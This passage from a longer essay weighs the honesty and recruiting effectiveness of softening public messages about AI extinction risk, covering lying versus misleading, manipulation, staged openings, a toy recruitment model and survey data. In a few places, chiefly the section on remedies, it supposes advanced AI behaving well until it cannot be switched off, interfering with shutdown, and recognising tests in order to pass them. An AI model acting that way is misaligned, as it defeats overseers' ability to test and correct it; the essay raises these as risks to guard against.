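A much angrier argument about softening concerned what experts tell politicians. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Leahy and Gabe accused many people in AI safety of lying to the public. The two had been talking to politicians, investors and researchers about halting progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They kept meeting people who privately agreed with a halt but publicly supported something milder, such as responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to meet safety conditions before building more capable systems. Their argument goes roughly like this:

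1. Many people in AI safety believe that a saner world would already have stopped all progress towards AGI, and that continuing brings a more than 10% chance that everyone dies.
2. They don't say this publicly, and they are much louder in support of milder policies.
3. Politicians and the public predictably conclude that most AI safety experts see an acceptable way to continue.
4. Hiding your beliefs in a way that predictably makes people believe something false is lying, whatever your intentions.
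5. These people are therefore lying.

Commenters disputed every premise of the accusation. One doubted that the accused held the belief in question, because many of them thought policies short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%. This commenter put the risk under 5% if a regulator required companies to have well-implemented scaling policies. Anyone who believes that is being sincere when they recommend such policies. Another, who had recently published views on scaling policies, denied hiding anything. They said they often pointed out that catastrophe would be less likely if the world built AI later and more slowly, but added that this would be costly and politically difficult.

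Leahy and Gabe had some evidence for the third premise, since people had often told them that they held a minority view within AI safety. They also objected that ARC, a research nonprofit, had described its version of the scaling policy as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. A commenter replied that this phrase doesn't imply that nothing better exists. Another answered that readers would take it to mean that a pause was too extreme to be worth discussing, and the first commenter retreated to saying that the phrase doesn't strongly imply it. The second commenter seems right about what an ordinary reader would infer.

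The most popular reply disputed the fourth premise. Its writer agreed that hiding beliefs this way is misleading, and perhaps dishonest, but said that people don't normally call it a lie. The writer added that campaigning for a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided they don't deny wanting $20. This is a good defence of people who ask for less than they want, but it works less well for people who also understate the danger. The minimum wage campaigner gives the same reason for both figures, that wages are too low, and voters can see that someone who thinks so might want more. An expert who recommends a scaling policy and lets people think it would make AI safe enough has misrepresented the problem as well as the preferred solution.

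One of the pair responded to the complaints in a follow-up post that defined lying even more broadly, as communicating anything that predictably makes others more wrong about the world or about the speaker's beliefs. People can lie in this sense by omission or misdirection, and even by accident. The writer accepted that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. But the definition is too broad to distinguish blunt speakers from evasive ones. If the defender was right about newcomers, someone who sincerely states the full claim that "AI could kill everyone" at a student stall would be lying, because people would predictably imagine a robot army and think the speaker foolish.

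Philosophers mostly use a narrower definition. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by making a statement they believe is false to someone else, intending that person to believe it. Lies of omission don't qualify, because the speaker makes no statement. Carson argues in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that every reasonable definition requires an insincere statement, though some writers count withholding information in order to deceive as lying. Someone who says that AI may put people out of work, and believes it, is not lying by any definition Carson accepts.

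The speaker may still be deceiving people. The same encyclopedia entry describes a woman whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She answers that her ex has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, a true statement made to deceive. An adviser could palter in the same way when a senator asks whether AI might escape human control. The adviser thinks it might, but replies, "What we should really worry about is terrorists using it to make a virus," hoping the senator will take that as a no.

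If we replace "lying" with "misleading" in Leahy and Gabe's fourth premise, the argument succeeds against anyone who fits the first three premises, but it doesn't show how many people do.

### Whether misleading is any better

Saul's *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) argues that, other things being equal, misleading someone is no better than lying to them, except in certain special contexts. If that is right, people who soften a message shouldn't take comfort, as they often do, in never having said anything false.

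One argument against Saul is that a listener who draws a false conclusion from a true statement is partly responsible for the mistake. According to a review of Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Saul replies by comparing two mugging victims. One keeps to safe streets, while the other walks through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet showing. The second did more to bring the mugging about, but the mugger is just as guilty. The reviewer was uneasy with the comparison because a mugging victim needn't do anything, whereas a listener has to form the false belief. That is true, but it doesn't excuse someone who means billions but tells newcomers that AI could kill millions. Newcomers have no reason to suspect the larger number, and, as Webber points out, anyone in a conversation has to assume that the other person is being cooperative.

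In *Better lie*, Rees goes further than Saul and argues that misleading is generally worse than lying because it takes advantage of more of the listener's trust and good will. A misleader needs the listener to accept what is asserted, as a liar does, but also to work out what the speaker must have meant.

Webber disagrees with Saul because he thinks lying damages trust more than misleading does. When we catch people misleading us, we learn not to rely on what they imply but can still rely on what they assert, whereas once we catch them lying, we can't rely on either. Webber's example is a television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked the former British home secretary Michael Howard the same yes-or-no question twelve times within two minutes and never got an answer. Viewers could see that Howard was avoiding the question, but they also saw how far he would go to avoid saying something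 false. A direct question can therefore still get the truth out of a misleader.

This is an advantage for a listener who knows what to ask. A congressional staffer who has read the 2023 extinction statement can interrupt a briefing on bioweapons to ask about loss of control, but a first-year student who has never heard the full claim wouldn't know to. Webber's argument therefore gives speakers some excuse for being evasive with experts but hardly any with newcomers, whom speakers most often want to protect from ideas that sound weird.

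Many speakers who soften their message don't intend to deceive anyone but don't notice how listeners take it. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, calls it negligent misleading when someone doesn't take enough care to avoid a misleading claim. Saul imagines a public health official who truthfully announces that confirmed Covid-19 rates are falling, without considering that many listeners don't know about a shortage of tests. Saul expects more care from officials and journalists than from the general public. By that standard, a student volunteer who repeats "AI could be really dangerous" has done little wrong, but the head of a research institute who says it to a parliamentary committee should have thought about how the committee would understand it.

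Saul also describes a case in which the official does explain the shortage, but somebody cuts the explanation before the interview goes viral. The official did nothing wrong, though Saul thinks experts sometimes have to step in and correct such mistakes. Staged openings are especially vulnerable to this kind of cut, because anyone who shares only the first minute of a talk shares only the mild part.

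### Manipulation and the publicity test

A commenter in a separate forum discussion described a strategy of starting with what sounds normal and introducing weirder ideas only when people are "super bought into the normal stuff", and called it dishonest or manipulative. The commenter also raised practical objections, for instance that it would lose sharp people who can tell when an argument is weak and spun. The moral objection depends largely on what the speaker is waiting for. Waiting until listeners understand enough to assess the full claim helps them judge it, but if the speaker waits until they have friends or a job in the group, they will find it harder to walk away even if the reasons for the full claim are poor.

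The person the commenter was answering wanted speakers to introduce their beliefs gently without misrepresenting them. This person's example was nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that a hostile AI might build. The person wasn't convinced that such machines were possible and thought the argument for an AI takeover worked without them, so they saw no reason to bring them up. The commenter suggested that speakers who do expect nanotechnology to matter should at least mention it, even if they then concentrate on something else. Either approach seems honest, since the listener hears the same conclusion with or without nanotechnology. But speakers can't leave out extinction in the same way, because it is the conclusion.

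The usual defence of staged openings is that all teaching needs an order, and nobody thinks a mathematics teacher deceives students by saving the conclusion of a proof for the end. *The Ethics of Manipulation* discusses a similar defence of nudges, which are subtle influences designed to steer people towards better choices. A doctor has to mention either the survival rate or the fatality rate first, so some people conclude that deliberately choosing the order isn't manipulative. The entry replies with the example of a man on a crowded subway car who can't avoid bumping into other passengers, and who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. The fact that he couldn't avoid bumping into people doesn't excuse what he did to his rival.

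A talk has to start somewhere, but that doesn't justify starting it wherever the speaker likes. A teacher can justify the order of a proof because each line gives the student a reason to accept the next. An opening that introduces AI risk in stages is justified in the same way if each step supports the one after it and the listener is free to stop and object.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most theories into those that define it as bypassing a person's reason, as trickery, or as pressure. On Alan Strudler's theory, which is of the first kind, you manipulate someone if you change their behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". His condition suggests the publicity test, in which speakers check whether their method would still work if the listener knew about it. A lecturer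 can tell the audience that she is starting with small failures because the big one will make more sense afterwards, and the order will still help them understand. An organiser who plans to mention extinction only after newcomers have made friends in the group could hardly tell them so and expect the plan to work.

The test also explains why Wildeford's advice to dress conventionally seems harmless, since everyone knows that people dress up to make a good impression and it works anyway. But the test can miss manipulation. The encyclopedia points out that nagging and peer pressure are manipulative even when everybody can see them, so a student society whose members openly frown at doubters would pass the test while putting improper pressure on newcomers. The test can also rule out behavior that wrongs no one, such as a footballer's feint.

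Theories that treat manipulation as trickery handle misplaced emphasis better. Robert Noggle's version, for example, covers attempts to make someone pay too much attention to something that matters less to their decision. The 28 minutes on bioweapons would count as manipulation if the adviser thinks takeover matters more and wants to keep the lawmakers from thinking about it.

A speaker can also be unfair by switching between a bold claim and a milder one that is easier to defend. This is called the motte-and-bailey fallacy, after a type of medieval castle with a pleasant courtyard that was hard to defend (the bailey) and a fortified mound to retreat to (the motte). Suppose a campaigner says that AI will probably kill everyone, and a sceptic objects. The campaigner replies, "I only mean that these systems are hard to control." When the sceptic agrees, the campaigner goes back to talking as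 if extinction were established.

Starting with the modest claim, as Ines recommended, doesn't prevent the fallacy. A speaker could get a whole audience to agree that AI is hard to control and then say, "So we all agree that it could kill us." To avoid this, the speaker has to say that the second claim is bolder and give new reasons for it. For AI x-risk, this includes explaining why systems might become far more capable than people and why nobody would be able to switch them off.

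### Four cases

An hour-long lecture might open with AI agents cheating on tests, explain why more capable agents would be harder to stop, and raise the risk of human extinction only after forty minutes. This changes only the order of the material, and the lecturer could show the outline on the first slide. If a student asks ten minutes in whether the lecturer thinks AI could kill everyone, "Yes, and I'll explain why later" would be an honest answer. "Let's leave that to Hollywood" would deliberately create a false impression without stating anything false. The same order is more likely to mislead over a six-week course, because students who drop out after the first week will never hear the full claim unless the lecturer mentions it at the start.

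In the second case, a campaigner fears extinction but talks publicly only about jobs. This isn't lying if the campaigner believes what they say. Whether it is manipulative depends on whether jobs are also one of their own reasons for the policy. If they want retraining for laid-off workers, and think it would help, then supporters get what they were promised. But suppose the campaigner asks workers to support a limit on the computing power used to train AI, and tells them it will protect their jobs while privately expecting that it won't. This fits Claudia Mills's description of manipulation, quoted in the encyclopedia, as offering bad reasons "disguised as good". The minimum wage defence doesn't cover this campaigner, because they are giving a false reason and not just asking for less.

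The campaigner might reply that saving everyone's life justifies a little manipulation. Most philosophers allow that a good enough outcome can outweigh the wrong of manipulating someone. The encyclopedia's example is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But on a common view, the manipulation still counts against the interrogator's choice, and it would be better to get the answer honestly if possible. So the campaigner would need to show that honesty would work less well, and can't just assume it because the stakes are high.

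Secrecy also has disadvantages for the campaigner. Grace, whose models of weirdness appeared earlier, thought that avoiding weirdness is mostly a kind of implicit misrepresentation. People may be respected less for being open, but Grace saw several benefits. Other people can make sense of what an open person does. Somebody who campaigns for foreign aid and then suddenly for space travel looks flaky unless they have explained the connection. A campaigner who has talked only about jobs will look just as flaky when they object to an AI system that threatens nobody's job. Open people also get more useful advice. If the campaigner pretends to care only about employment, economists will offer ideas about employment, and nobody will point out a flaw in the plan to prevent extinction.

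The third case is an adviser who briefs lawmakers on bioweapons and discusses takeover fully and truthfully if anyone asks. A commenter on the 2023 dispute, who had talked to people in AI policy while helping to assess a grant, thought that many of them spoke about bioweapons because lawmakers took that danger more seriously, though some would deny being more worried about takeover. The commenter didn't consider this lying, since people in politics leave many of their beliefs unsaid. It would become a lie if a lawmaker asked directly about takeover and the adviser implied that the risk was lower than they believed. The commenter suspected that many would do that, but admitted having no specific evidence.

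Another commenter cited a US Senate hearing in which Senator Peters asked Jason Matheny, a prominent figure in AI policy, what risk artificial general intelligence posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny said, "I don't know", called it a really difficult question, and then recommended audits and oversight of computing power. The commenter thought this misrepresented Matheny's beliefs, while another participant thought calling the answer a lie was a stretch. Nobody in the discussion knew what Matheny believed, and someone who is very uncertain can sincerely answer "I don't know". An uncertain adviser could still tell a committee more by adding, "but I can't rule out that it kills everyone," if that is what they think.

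An adviser who answers when asked keeps the credibility that Webber values. However, lawmakers rely on advisers partly to learn what to ask. And if a lawmaker does ask what the main dangers are, leaving out the one the adviser fears most makes the answer misleading. Times Higher Education's *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*, another review of Saul's book, mentions the witness box as a place where misleading may be more acceptable than lying. That makes sense in a trial, where a lawyer can cross-examine the witness, but a private briefing usually has no cross-examiner, so the adviser should volunteer more.

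The last case is a group with one message for its members and another for the public. This is harmless if only the vocabulary differs. A group might discuss mesa-optimisation among its researchers and tell visitors that a trained system can end up with goals its makers didn't choose. A visitor at the researchers' meeting would be confused, but wouldn't feel cheated. It is misleading if the group tells the public it exists to make AI fair to workers and tells its members it exists to prevent extinction. Visitors who learned this from the members' strategy document would want to know why nobody had told them, and some would leave.

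Leahy and Gabe made a similar complaint about industry leaders, saying many would privately agree that progress towards AGI should stop but wouldn't say so publicly. The follow-up post added that people who hear the private version tend to feel trusted, so they don't object that everyone else is hearing something different. It can also be hard to find anyone in such a group who is personally deceiving people. The volunteers at the public stall may have heard only the public message and repeat it in good faith, in which case the people who wrote both messages are responsible.

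## How many people each opening brings in

An honest staged opening is worth using only if it does better than a blunt one. Suppose a hundred students hear a gentle talk about AI x-risk, and six of them come to take the full claim seriously. If four of the six would have done so after a blunt talk too, the gentle opening added only two. If a blunt talk would also have won over one other student, who found the gentle one dull and left, the net gain was one.

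A counterfactual recruit is someone who engages after the opening the speaker used but would not have engaged after the alternative. The gentle talk had two, and the blunt talk would have had one, the bored student. A speaker can't observe either number, because both depend on how the audience would have responded to the talk that wasn't given.

### Four kinds of listener

Suppose that out of every hundred listeners, *a* would respond to either opening, *b* only to a mild one, *c* only to a blunt one, and the rest to neither.

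Listeners who respond to a blunt opening have already heard the full claim, but those who respond to a mild one still have to get there. Let sA be the chance that someone who would respond to either opening goes on from the milder claim to the full one, and sB the same chance for someone who responds only to the mild opening. The number of recruits per hundred listeners is then:

- Blunt opening: a + c
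- Staged opening: sA·a + sB·b

So the staged opening brings in more people when:

sB·b > (1 − sA)·a + c

The left side is the number of counterfactual recruits that staging gains, and the right side is the number it loses. Those lost are either people who would have taken the full claim seriously at once but don't get that far after a mild start, or people who would have listened only to a blunt speaker.

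Here is an example with invented numbers, taking sA as 0.8:

| Listeners who respond to | Per hundred | Recruits from a blunt opening | Recruits from a staged opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either opening | a = 4 | 4 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |
| Only a mild opening | b = 10 | 0 | sB × 10 |
| Only a blunt opening | c = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 85 | 0 | 0 |

The blunt opening brings in 5 recruits. The staged opening brings in 6.2 if sB is 0.3 and 4.2 if sB is 0.1, and the two openings tie when sB is 0.18. Whether sB is 0.3 or 0.1, 14 people are interested at the end of the mild introduction, compared with 5 after the blunt one, so a speaker who gives the mild introduction will think the evening went nearly three times as well.

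sB is probably lower than sA, because the people who respond only to a mild opening are by definition those whom the full claim puts off when they hear it first. How much lower depends on whether people tend to stop at the milder claim.

At an sB of 0.1, 9.8 of the 14 interested listeners stop short, but they may still be worth something. If each is worth a fraction v of a full recruit, the staged opening is worth 4.2 + 9.8v, which passes 5 once v is above about 0.08. The staged opening is therefore better if twelve people who merely think AI is hard to control do as much good as one who takes extinction seriously. That condition seems easy to meet, but v can also be negative. Someone who has only heard about misbehaving recommendation feeds may spend years campaigning for a remedy that does nothing about extinction, and may take money and attention from people working on it. If v is −0.1,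 the staged opening is worth only 3.2.

One assumption in the model favors blunt speakers. It counts everyone who responds to them as having understood, although some will have pictured an army of robots.

### Listeners who need a gentler start

The case for staging depends mostly on b. One commenter on Ines's post argued that a mild start has a large counterfactual effect if it appeals to people who would otherwise never have agreed, even if some of them end up doing work that matters less for x-risk. The commenter added that the case is stronger still if few of the people who would have listened to the weird version stop at the mild one. In the model's terms, this argument relies on a large b, a positive v and an sA close to 1.

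A newcomer to effective altruism described being one of the people in b. The newcomer had looked for information on AI risk and found the paperclip maximizer, followed by "foom", a nickname for a sudden explosion in an AI's intelligence. The newcomer thought "this is stupid" and stopped reading without weighing the arguments. The newcomer later reconsidered after reading an essay in which a blogger argued for taking AI seriously without any of the parts that sounded like science fiction. Another former sceptic changed their mind after hearing an example of AI risk that didn't seem exaggerated for effect.

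The newcomer compared the two approaches to sales techniques. In the newcomer's view, opening with paperclips is like making a huge demand to get a customer's attention, and it fails because the customer walks away before hearing any evidence. The newcomer preferred the maxim that a salesperson should stop talking once the customer agrees to buy. The "sale" here is getting someone to think of alignment as a serious problem.

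These stories show that b is above zero and that it includes people who were already curious. But they are stronger evidence against strange illustrations than against bluntness. The blogger's rule was that premises have to be more plausible than the conclusion, so the essay argued from an AI's speed, memory and skill at planning, which most people readily grant, and avoided nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement and superhuman powers of manipulation. A blunt speaker can follow the same rule by saying that AI could kill everyone and then arguing from those same plausible premises. Some people who seem to need a milder claim may only need better premises, in which case a good blunt speaker would move them from b to a.

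It is also unclear how often newcomers encounter the kind of opening that put this one off. One person replied that few AI safety people they knew used such extreme arguments in outreach. The newcomer, who had learned about the subject entirely online, acknowledged that their experience might be unusual.

The newcomer's story also shows that a failed opening isn't always final. This person rejected the subject and later came back to it, whereas the model gives each listener only one chance. A commenter in a different discussion pointed out that nobody can control the order in which people meet these ideas, because blog posts, papers and social media arguments reach beginners and experts alike. A student who enjoys a gentle talk may search for "AI existential risk" that evening and find the paperclip example, and another who was bored by the talk may find the same page and be fascinated. The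 choice of opening matters less the more people read on their own.

### Listeners whom a gentle start puts off

The commenter who called gradual disclosure manipulative also thought it would attract the wrong people. Many of the central arguments can't be made to sound normal, the commenter argued, so a speaker who wants to sound normal has to leave them out or use much weaker ones. Sharp listeners who would have stayed for a clearer and more candid case notice the weak arguments and leave, and the speaker is left with people who are put off by anything that resembles science fiction. The commenter thought that saying what you believe, admitting that it is weird and explaining why you believe it anyway would recruit more of the people most likely to solve the alignment problem.

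This selection argument is about who comes as well as how many, and who comes can outweigh a large difference in numbers. If the one listener per hundred who responds only to bluntness is worth three ordinary recruits, the blunt opening in the example is worth 7, and staging does better only if sB exceeds 0.38. If that listener is worth ten, the blunt opening is worth 14, and staging can only match it if everyone who responds to the mild opening goes on to the full claim.

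Sophia, who defended Ines's advice, was also concerned about how newcomers reason but drew the opposite lesson. *All of Sophia's Comments + Replies* argues that organisers who feel they must communicate everything important say too much too fast, which makes their reasoning harder to follow. In Sophia's view, rushing people to a conclusion puts off exactly those who want to think for themselves and won't accept an argument with missing steps.

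Both sides therefore expect the other's approach to drive away the best listeners, and both could be right. A vague talk about AI being "really dangerous" and a bare announcement that everyone may die both leave out the reasons, so a careful listener has grounds to distrust either. The selection argument is a good objection to speakers who soften their message by using weaker arguments. It is much less convincing against a lecturer who presents strong arguments in a gentle order and answers honestly when asked where they lead.

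Nobody in these discussions had counted the sharp listeners who walked out of a gentle talk, so c could be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Bluntness may also attract people who enjoy dramatic ideas, and they don't necessarily have good judgement or the ability to notice a mistake in a proof.

The commenter who favoured candour advised speakers facing smart programmers who are wary of science fiction to be friendly and patient, ask about the other person's view, show their reasoning, and be open about the weird beliefs while acknowledging how they sound. This approach is meant to keep the listeners in b without losing those in c, and it demands a lot from the speaker.

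### Few speakers can soften well

Alignment researcher Rohin Shah, the critic who debated Sophia, first guessed that 50 people could soften the case for AI risk well, then lowered the guess to 30. Shah could name perhaps 20 of the original 50 in advance. Shah agreed in principle that a mild opening could bring in more people, but would not have told a random effective altruist to try one.

*A basic argument for AI risk* (Sempere, 2022) quotes a separate estimate from Shah, who guessed that around 50 people could make a case for working on alignment that Shah wouldn't find clearly flawed, whether or not it sounded weird. Shah had tried this with at least 19 people, and two succeeded. One argued that AI risk is "non-trivially likely", and the other that it is speculative but worth investigating.

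Sempere found this surprising and spent 45 minutes writing an argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An entity with unlimited, godlike intelligence would be very frightening.
2. AI systems are gaining ability and responsibility every year, so they may eventually show some of the same dangers.
3. Nobody can guarantee that such systems will be friendly to people, and the existing proposals for making them so are untested.
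4. Without a guarantee, bad outcomes might happen, and because these systems will affect so many people, it is worth a lot to steer them well.

Sempere's argument is easy to follow and opens with something fairly startling, but it never mentions anyone dying, and it describes a bad outcome only as "This would be bad." Sempere was trying to make the argument sound and may not have been thinking of newcomers. But a reader could accept every step without realizing that the worry was extinction, which suggests that even a careful person can easily leave out the severity when writing quickly.

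Two successes in 19 is a poor rate, though a single strict judge decided what counted. If it is close to typical, it is a problem for blunt speakers too, because they have to defend the claim as soon as somebody asks why. A blunt speaker who lacks skill loses listeners or leaves them picturing robots. An unskilled gentle speaker keeps the listeners but doesn't get the content across, so b looks impressive while sB falls towards zero, and this failure is harder to notice because nobody objects.

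Sophia concluded instead that if few people understand the case for AI risk well enough to explain it in plain English, few should be trying to convince others of it. Another participant agreed that it would be better for fewer people to hear about these ideas if those who did heard them from someone with a deep understanding. This person thought Yudkowsky's subjects and style of argument would seem far weirder if Yudkowsky weren't good at explaining complicated things.

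That advice is hard to follow at a university where only a second-year student is willing to run the stall. A volunteer who can't make the argument can still give people a book that explains it well.

### A few devoted people or many who don't mind

The formula counts only recruits, which makes sense only if putting everybody else off does the speaker little harm. Katja Grace explains when that is so by modelling weirdness as a divisive trait. Somebody who wants a job and an ordinary social life needs most people to think they are basically all right, while somebody who wants a donor for an experimental research organisation, or a partner who will move to another continent, needs a few people to like them a great deal. If you need strong approval from only a few people, you want reactions to vary as much as possible, so a trait that 90% of people dislike may be a good one to have if the other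 10% love it.

Suppose we score listeners' enthusiasm from 0 to 10, and a gentle talk leaves all one hundred listeners at 5, while a blunt talk leaves 95 of them at 2 and the other five at 9. The gentle talk has the higher average, 5 against 2.35. But if people need to reach 8 before they change careers, the blunt talk produces five new researchers and the gentle talk none. If they need to reach only 4 to support a bill, the gentle talk produces a hundred supporters and the blunt talk five.

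Grace added two qualifications. A trait that 40% of people love and the rest don't mind is better than a divisive one, so a speaker should look for one like that first. And people who dislike a speaker often come to dislike the speaker's ideas, which matters more to someone spreading an idea than to someone looking for friends. The 95 listeners at 2 may tell other people that AI risk is for cranks. The newcomer who was put off by the paperclips complained that extreme talk about AI also hurts effective altruists working on other causes, because it makes the whole movement look weird.

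A lecture meant to recruit safety researchers can succeed by persuading only a few people, because the field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Around 600 of them did technical research. A lecture that produced three more technical researchers would increase that group by half a percent, so the speaker could accept boring or annoying many students.

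Sophia distinguished between how many people could become interested and how many a group can engage deeply at once, and the second can matter more. In the example with an sB of 0.3, the staged opening interests 14 people, 6.2 of whom will go on to the full claim if somebody keeps talking to them. If the organisers have time for only five and can't tell which people those are, they get about 2.2 recruits, fewer than half as many as with the blunt opening. Another user hated the idea of "not having capacity for people", pointing out that newcomers can keep normal jobs, donate, read and go to local meetings. Sophia agreed, and explained that the limit was the effort it takes to give people a nuanced understanding and make them feel free to disagree.

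Established AI researchers are a harder case than students. The speaker hopes a few will change what they study, which is a lot to ask. But the rest review papers and decide whom to hire, so a new field needs them at least to tolerate it.

Many of them may already accept the milder claim. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on. In a separate survey, just 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as the thing that most worried them about AI.

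A speaker who uses half an hour to persuade such an audience that AI could be dangerous is mostly telling them what they already think. Many of them don't know how ordinary danger could lead to extinction, so explaining that would be a better use of the time. The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas like instrumental convergence. This suggests that explaining such ideas might persuade people, but the causation could run the other way, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

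A speaker addressing voters needs broad consent. If the milder claim is reason enough to support a bill, somebody who accepts only that claim votes the same way as somebody who accepts the full one, so v is 1 and the staged opening in the example beats the blunt one by 14 to 5. The 85 people who respond to neither opening can also vote, so if a blunt campaign turns 20 of them into active opponents, it needs 20 extra supporters to break even. Message tests could show whether talk of extinction does turn voters away. In Grace's model, the hostility is assumed rather than measured.

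The value of v also depends on the bill. A voter who worries about hacking will support safety tests for models that could attack a power grid, but may see no reason for a permanent ban on superintelligence. For a campaigner who wants the ban, v could be close to zero even among voters.

Lawmakers fall in between, because a bill needs one or two committed sponsors and then a majority. A divisive message might attract the sponsors but still lose the vote. A campaigner could sensibly be blunt in private with a possible sponsor and emphasize familiar dangers more with the whole chamber, provided both audiences can find out what the campaigner believes.

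### How people came into the field

One way to estimate the model's numbers would be to ask people who work on AI risk how they got there. Asya reports the best data of this kind in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Asya works for Coefficient Giving, a large AI safety funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, on the team that pays for university groups, courses and workshops. In 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to list, without prompting, the four biggest influences on their careers.

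| Influence | Respondents who listed it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% |

Yudkowsky's two-to-one lead over MacAskill doesn't show that blunt openings bring in more people than gentle ones. MacAskill, who is best known for writing about effective altruism, could count as a gentle opening, but much of Yudkowsky's writing is about how to think clearly, and one of his popular works is a Harry Potter story. University groups, the biggest influence on the list, can't be assigned to either side, since one group may begin with malaria nets and another with the end of the world. The figures do show that some people engage despite blunt writing.

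Asya also collected career stories, which include both routes. Marius, who later founded the research organisation Apollo, was given Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015 and then trained in machine learning to work on AI safety. Aric took a much gentler route. He searched online for the most effective charities in his late teens, discovered effective altruism some years later, and left a 2022 workshop persuaded that AI safety was very important.

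Ryan, who co-leads a training programme for safety researchers, fits neither description. He read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story and the forum LessWrong in high school but didn't expect human-level AI any time soon. He came back to the idea around 2020 through effective altruism. He moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter, and then to AI after reading *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. Anyone who had recorded only his reaction in high school would have counted him as someone the subject failed to reach.

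Aric's story shows that sB isn't zero, at least for people who start with charity. To estimate it, we would need to know how many others searched for effective charities, gave some money to one and never thought about AI. A survey of people who work on catastrophic risks would miss them, along with students who heard a blunt talk, laughed it off and went into unrelated careers. For the formula, we need the number of people who started on each route, and the survey counts only those who ended up working on these risks.

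Many people also arrive without a planned opening. A 2024 survey of effective altruists classified 1,196 accounts of how people first heard of the movement. About 31% involved active outreach, such as an advertisement or a talk, and another 24% involved coming across something effective altruists had made. The remaining 45% involved neither, such as when a friend mentioned it. The most engaged members were more likely to have first heard from a personal contact or a local group. That may be because a friend has time to answer questions, or because people with friends in a movement are more likely to stay regardless of what they hear first.

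A survey asking people which arguments changed their minds would be more useful. A commenter on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* described one with 70 respondents, summarising it as "what converted you", but offered to share the results only privately. Even if they were published, the results would leave out people who were never converted.

The obvious remedy is an experiment in which researchers randomly assign each audience one of the openings and check a year later who has accepted the full claim. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5 and 6.2 recruits per hundred, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, they would need nearly 6,000 listeners for each opening. A student group that talks to 300 newcomers a year would take almost four decades to reach enough people for both, so no organiser can learn from experience which opening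 recruits more. A hundred such groups could gather enough listeners in about five months if they pooled their records. Counting who comes back the following week would be faster, but in the invented example it would give 14 for the staged opening and 5 for the blunt one, even when the blunt one recruits more people to the full claim.

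## Whether people stop at the milder claim

In the invented example, a staged opening does worse than a blunt one when few of the people who respond only to a mild start go on to consider the claim about extinction. The rest accept the milder claim and stop there. That would do no harm if both claims called for the same remedies, as Ines assumed when suggesting that general audiences may never need to hear about paperclip maximizers.

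### Remedies that suit only the smaller failures

If Ines was right, someone who spends a career fixing recommendation feeds is helping to prevent extinction without knowing it.

Shah answered that the premise is "just not true", because people can deal with the smaller failures in ways that have little to do with extinction. Shah gave three examples:

1. Technology companies could keep a simple backup ready, such as the date-ordered feed mentioned earlier.
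2. Campaigners could get companies to avoid the kinds of AI that are prone to these failures, for instance by winning a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.
3. Engineers could go back to simpler systems that follow a list of rules, which a person can read and check.

Shah thought most of these would help only slightly against extinction. A backup works only if somebody notices the trouble in time and the AI doesn't interfere with the switch. An AI capable of killing everyone would have good reason to behave well until nobody could switch it off. A weapons ban takes one tool away from a system that could probably find others. Rule-based systems are safer for the company that adopts them, but they can't do what the most advanced models do, so the companies competing to build those models would keep building them. This was Shah's main reason for continuing to give people the weird version.

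Some measures help with both. A measure will probably help against extinction if it applies to the most capable systems and still works when a system tries to get around it. Whistleblower protection meets that standard fairly well, since an employee can report a lab for hiding either a bioweapons danger or a model's attempts to escape. A commenter on *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* thought such protection doesn't fix everything but would leave the world better off. Testing before release does less well. A team can check both whether a model can help design a virus and whether it deceives its operators, but a model that recognises the test may behave until the test is over. A limit on the computing power used for training would slow every danger that grows with capability, whatever a voter's reason for supporting the limit.

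Someone who has accepted only that AI is hard to control may therefore support a useful measure, but they have no way to tell that whistleblower laws matter more than a date-ordered feed.

### Getting from the normal version to the weird one

The commenter who called gradual disclosure manipulative also doubted it could work. Newcomers can read about AI risk in any order, so researchers could hide the stranger parts only by working in private, and the commenter thought a lot of the research would then never happen.

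A gentle start also only postpones the arguments that can't be made to sound normal. The speaker eventually has to say that an AI might improve itself until it is more capable than any human, and a listener who has accepted the ordinary claims about software may still balk at that one.

The commenter also worried about timing. If the founders of a research field keep it respectable now and plan to turn to extinction risk later, it is unclear how they would know when to do so or why the field would follow. Five hundred researchers who had built careers on recommendation feeds, for example, would have grants, students and journals for that work, and little reason to drop it if told that the real subject was always extinction. The commenter feared that such a field would never turn to extinction risk, and that work of little relevance would dilute it permanently.

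This is a good objection to starting a whole field or a long campaign with the milder claim. It hardly applies to an hour-long lecture, because the lecturer knows when the stronger claim will come and nobody in the audience has built a career on the milder one.

### How much time there is

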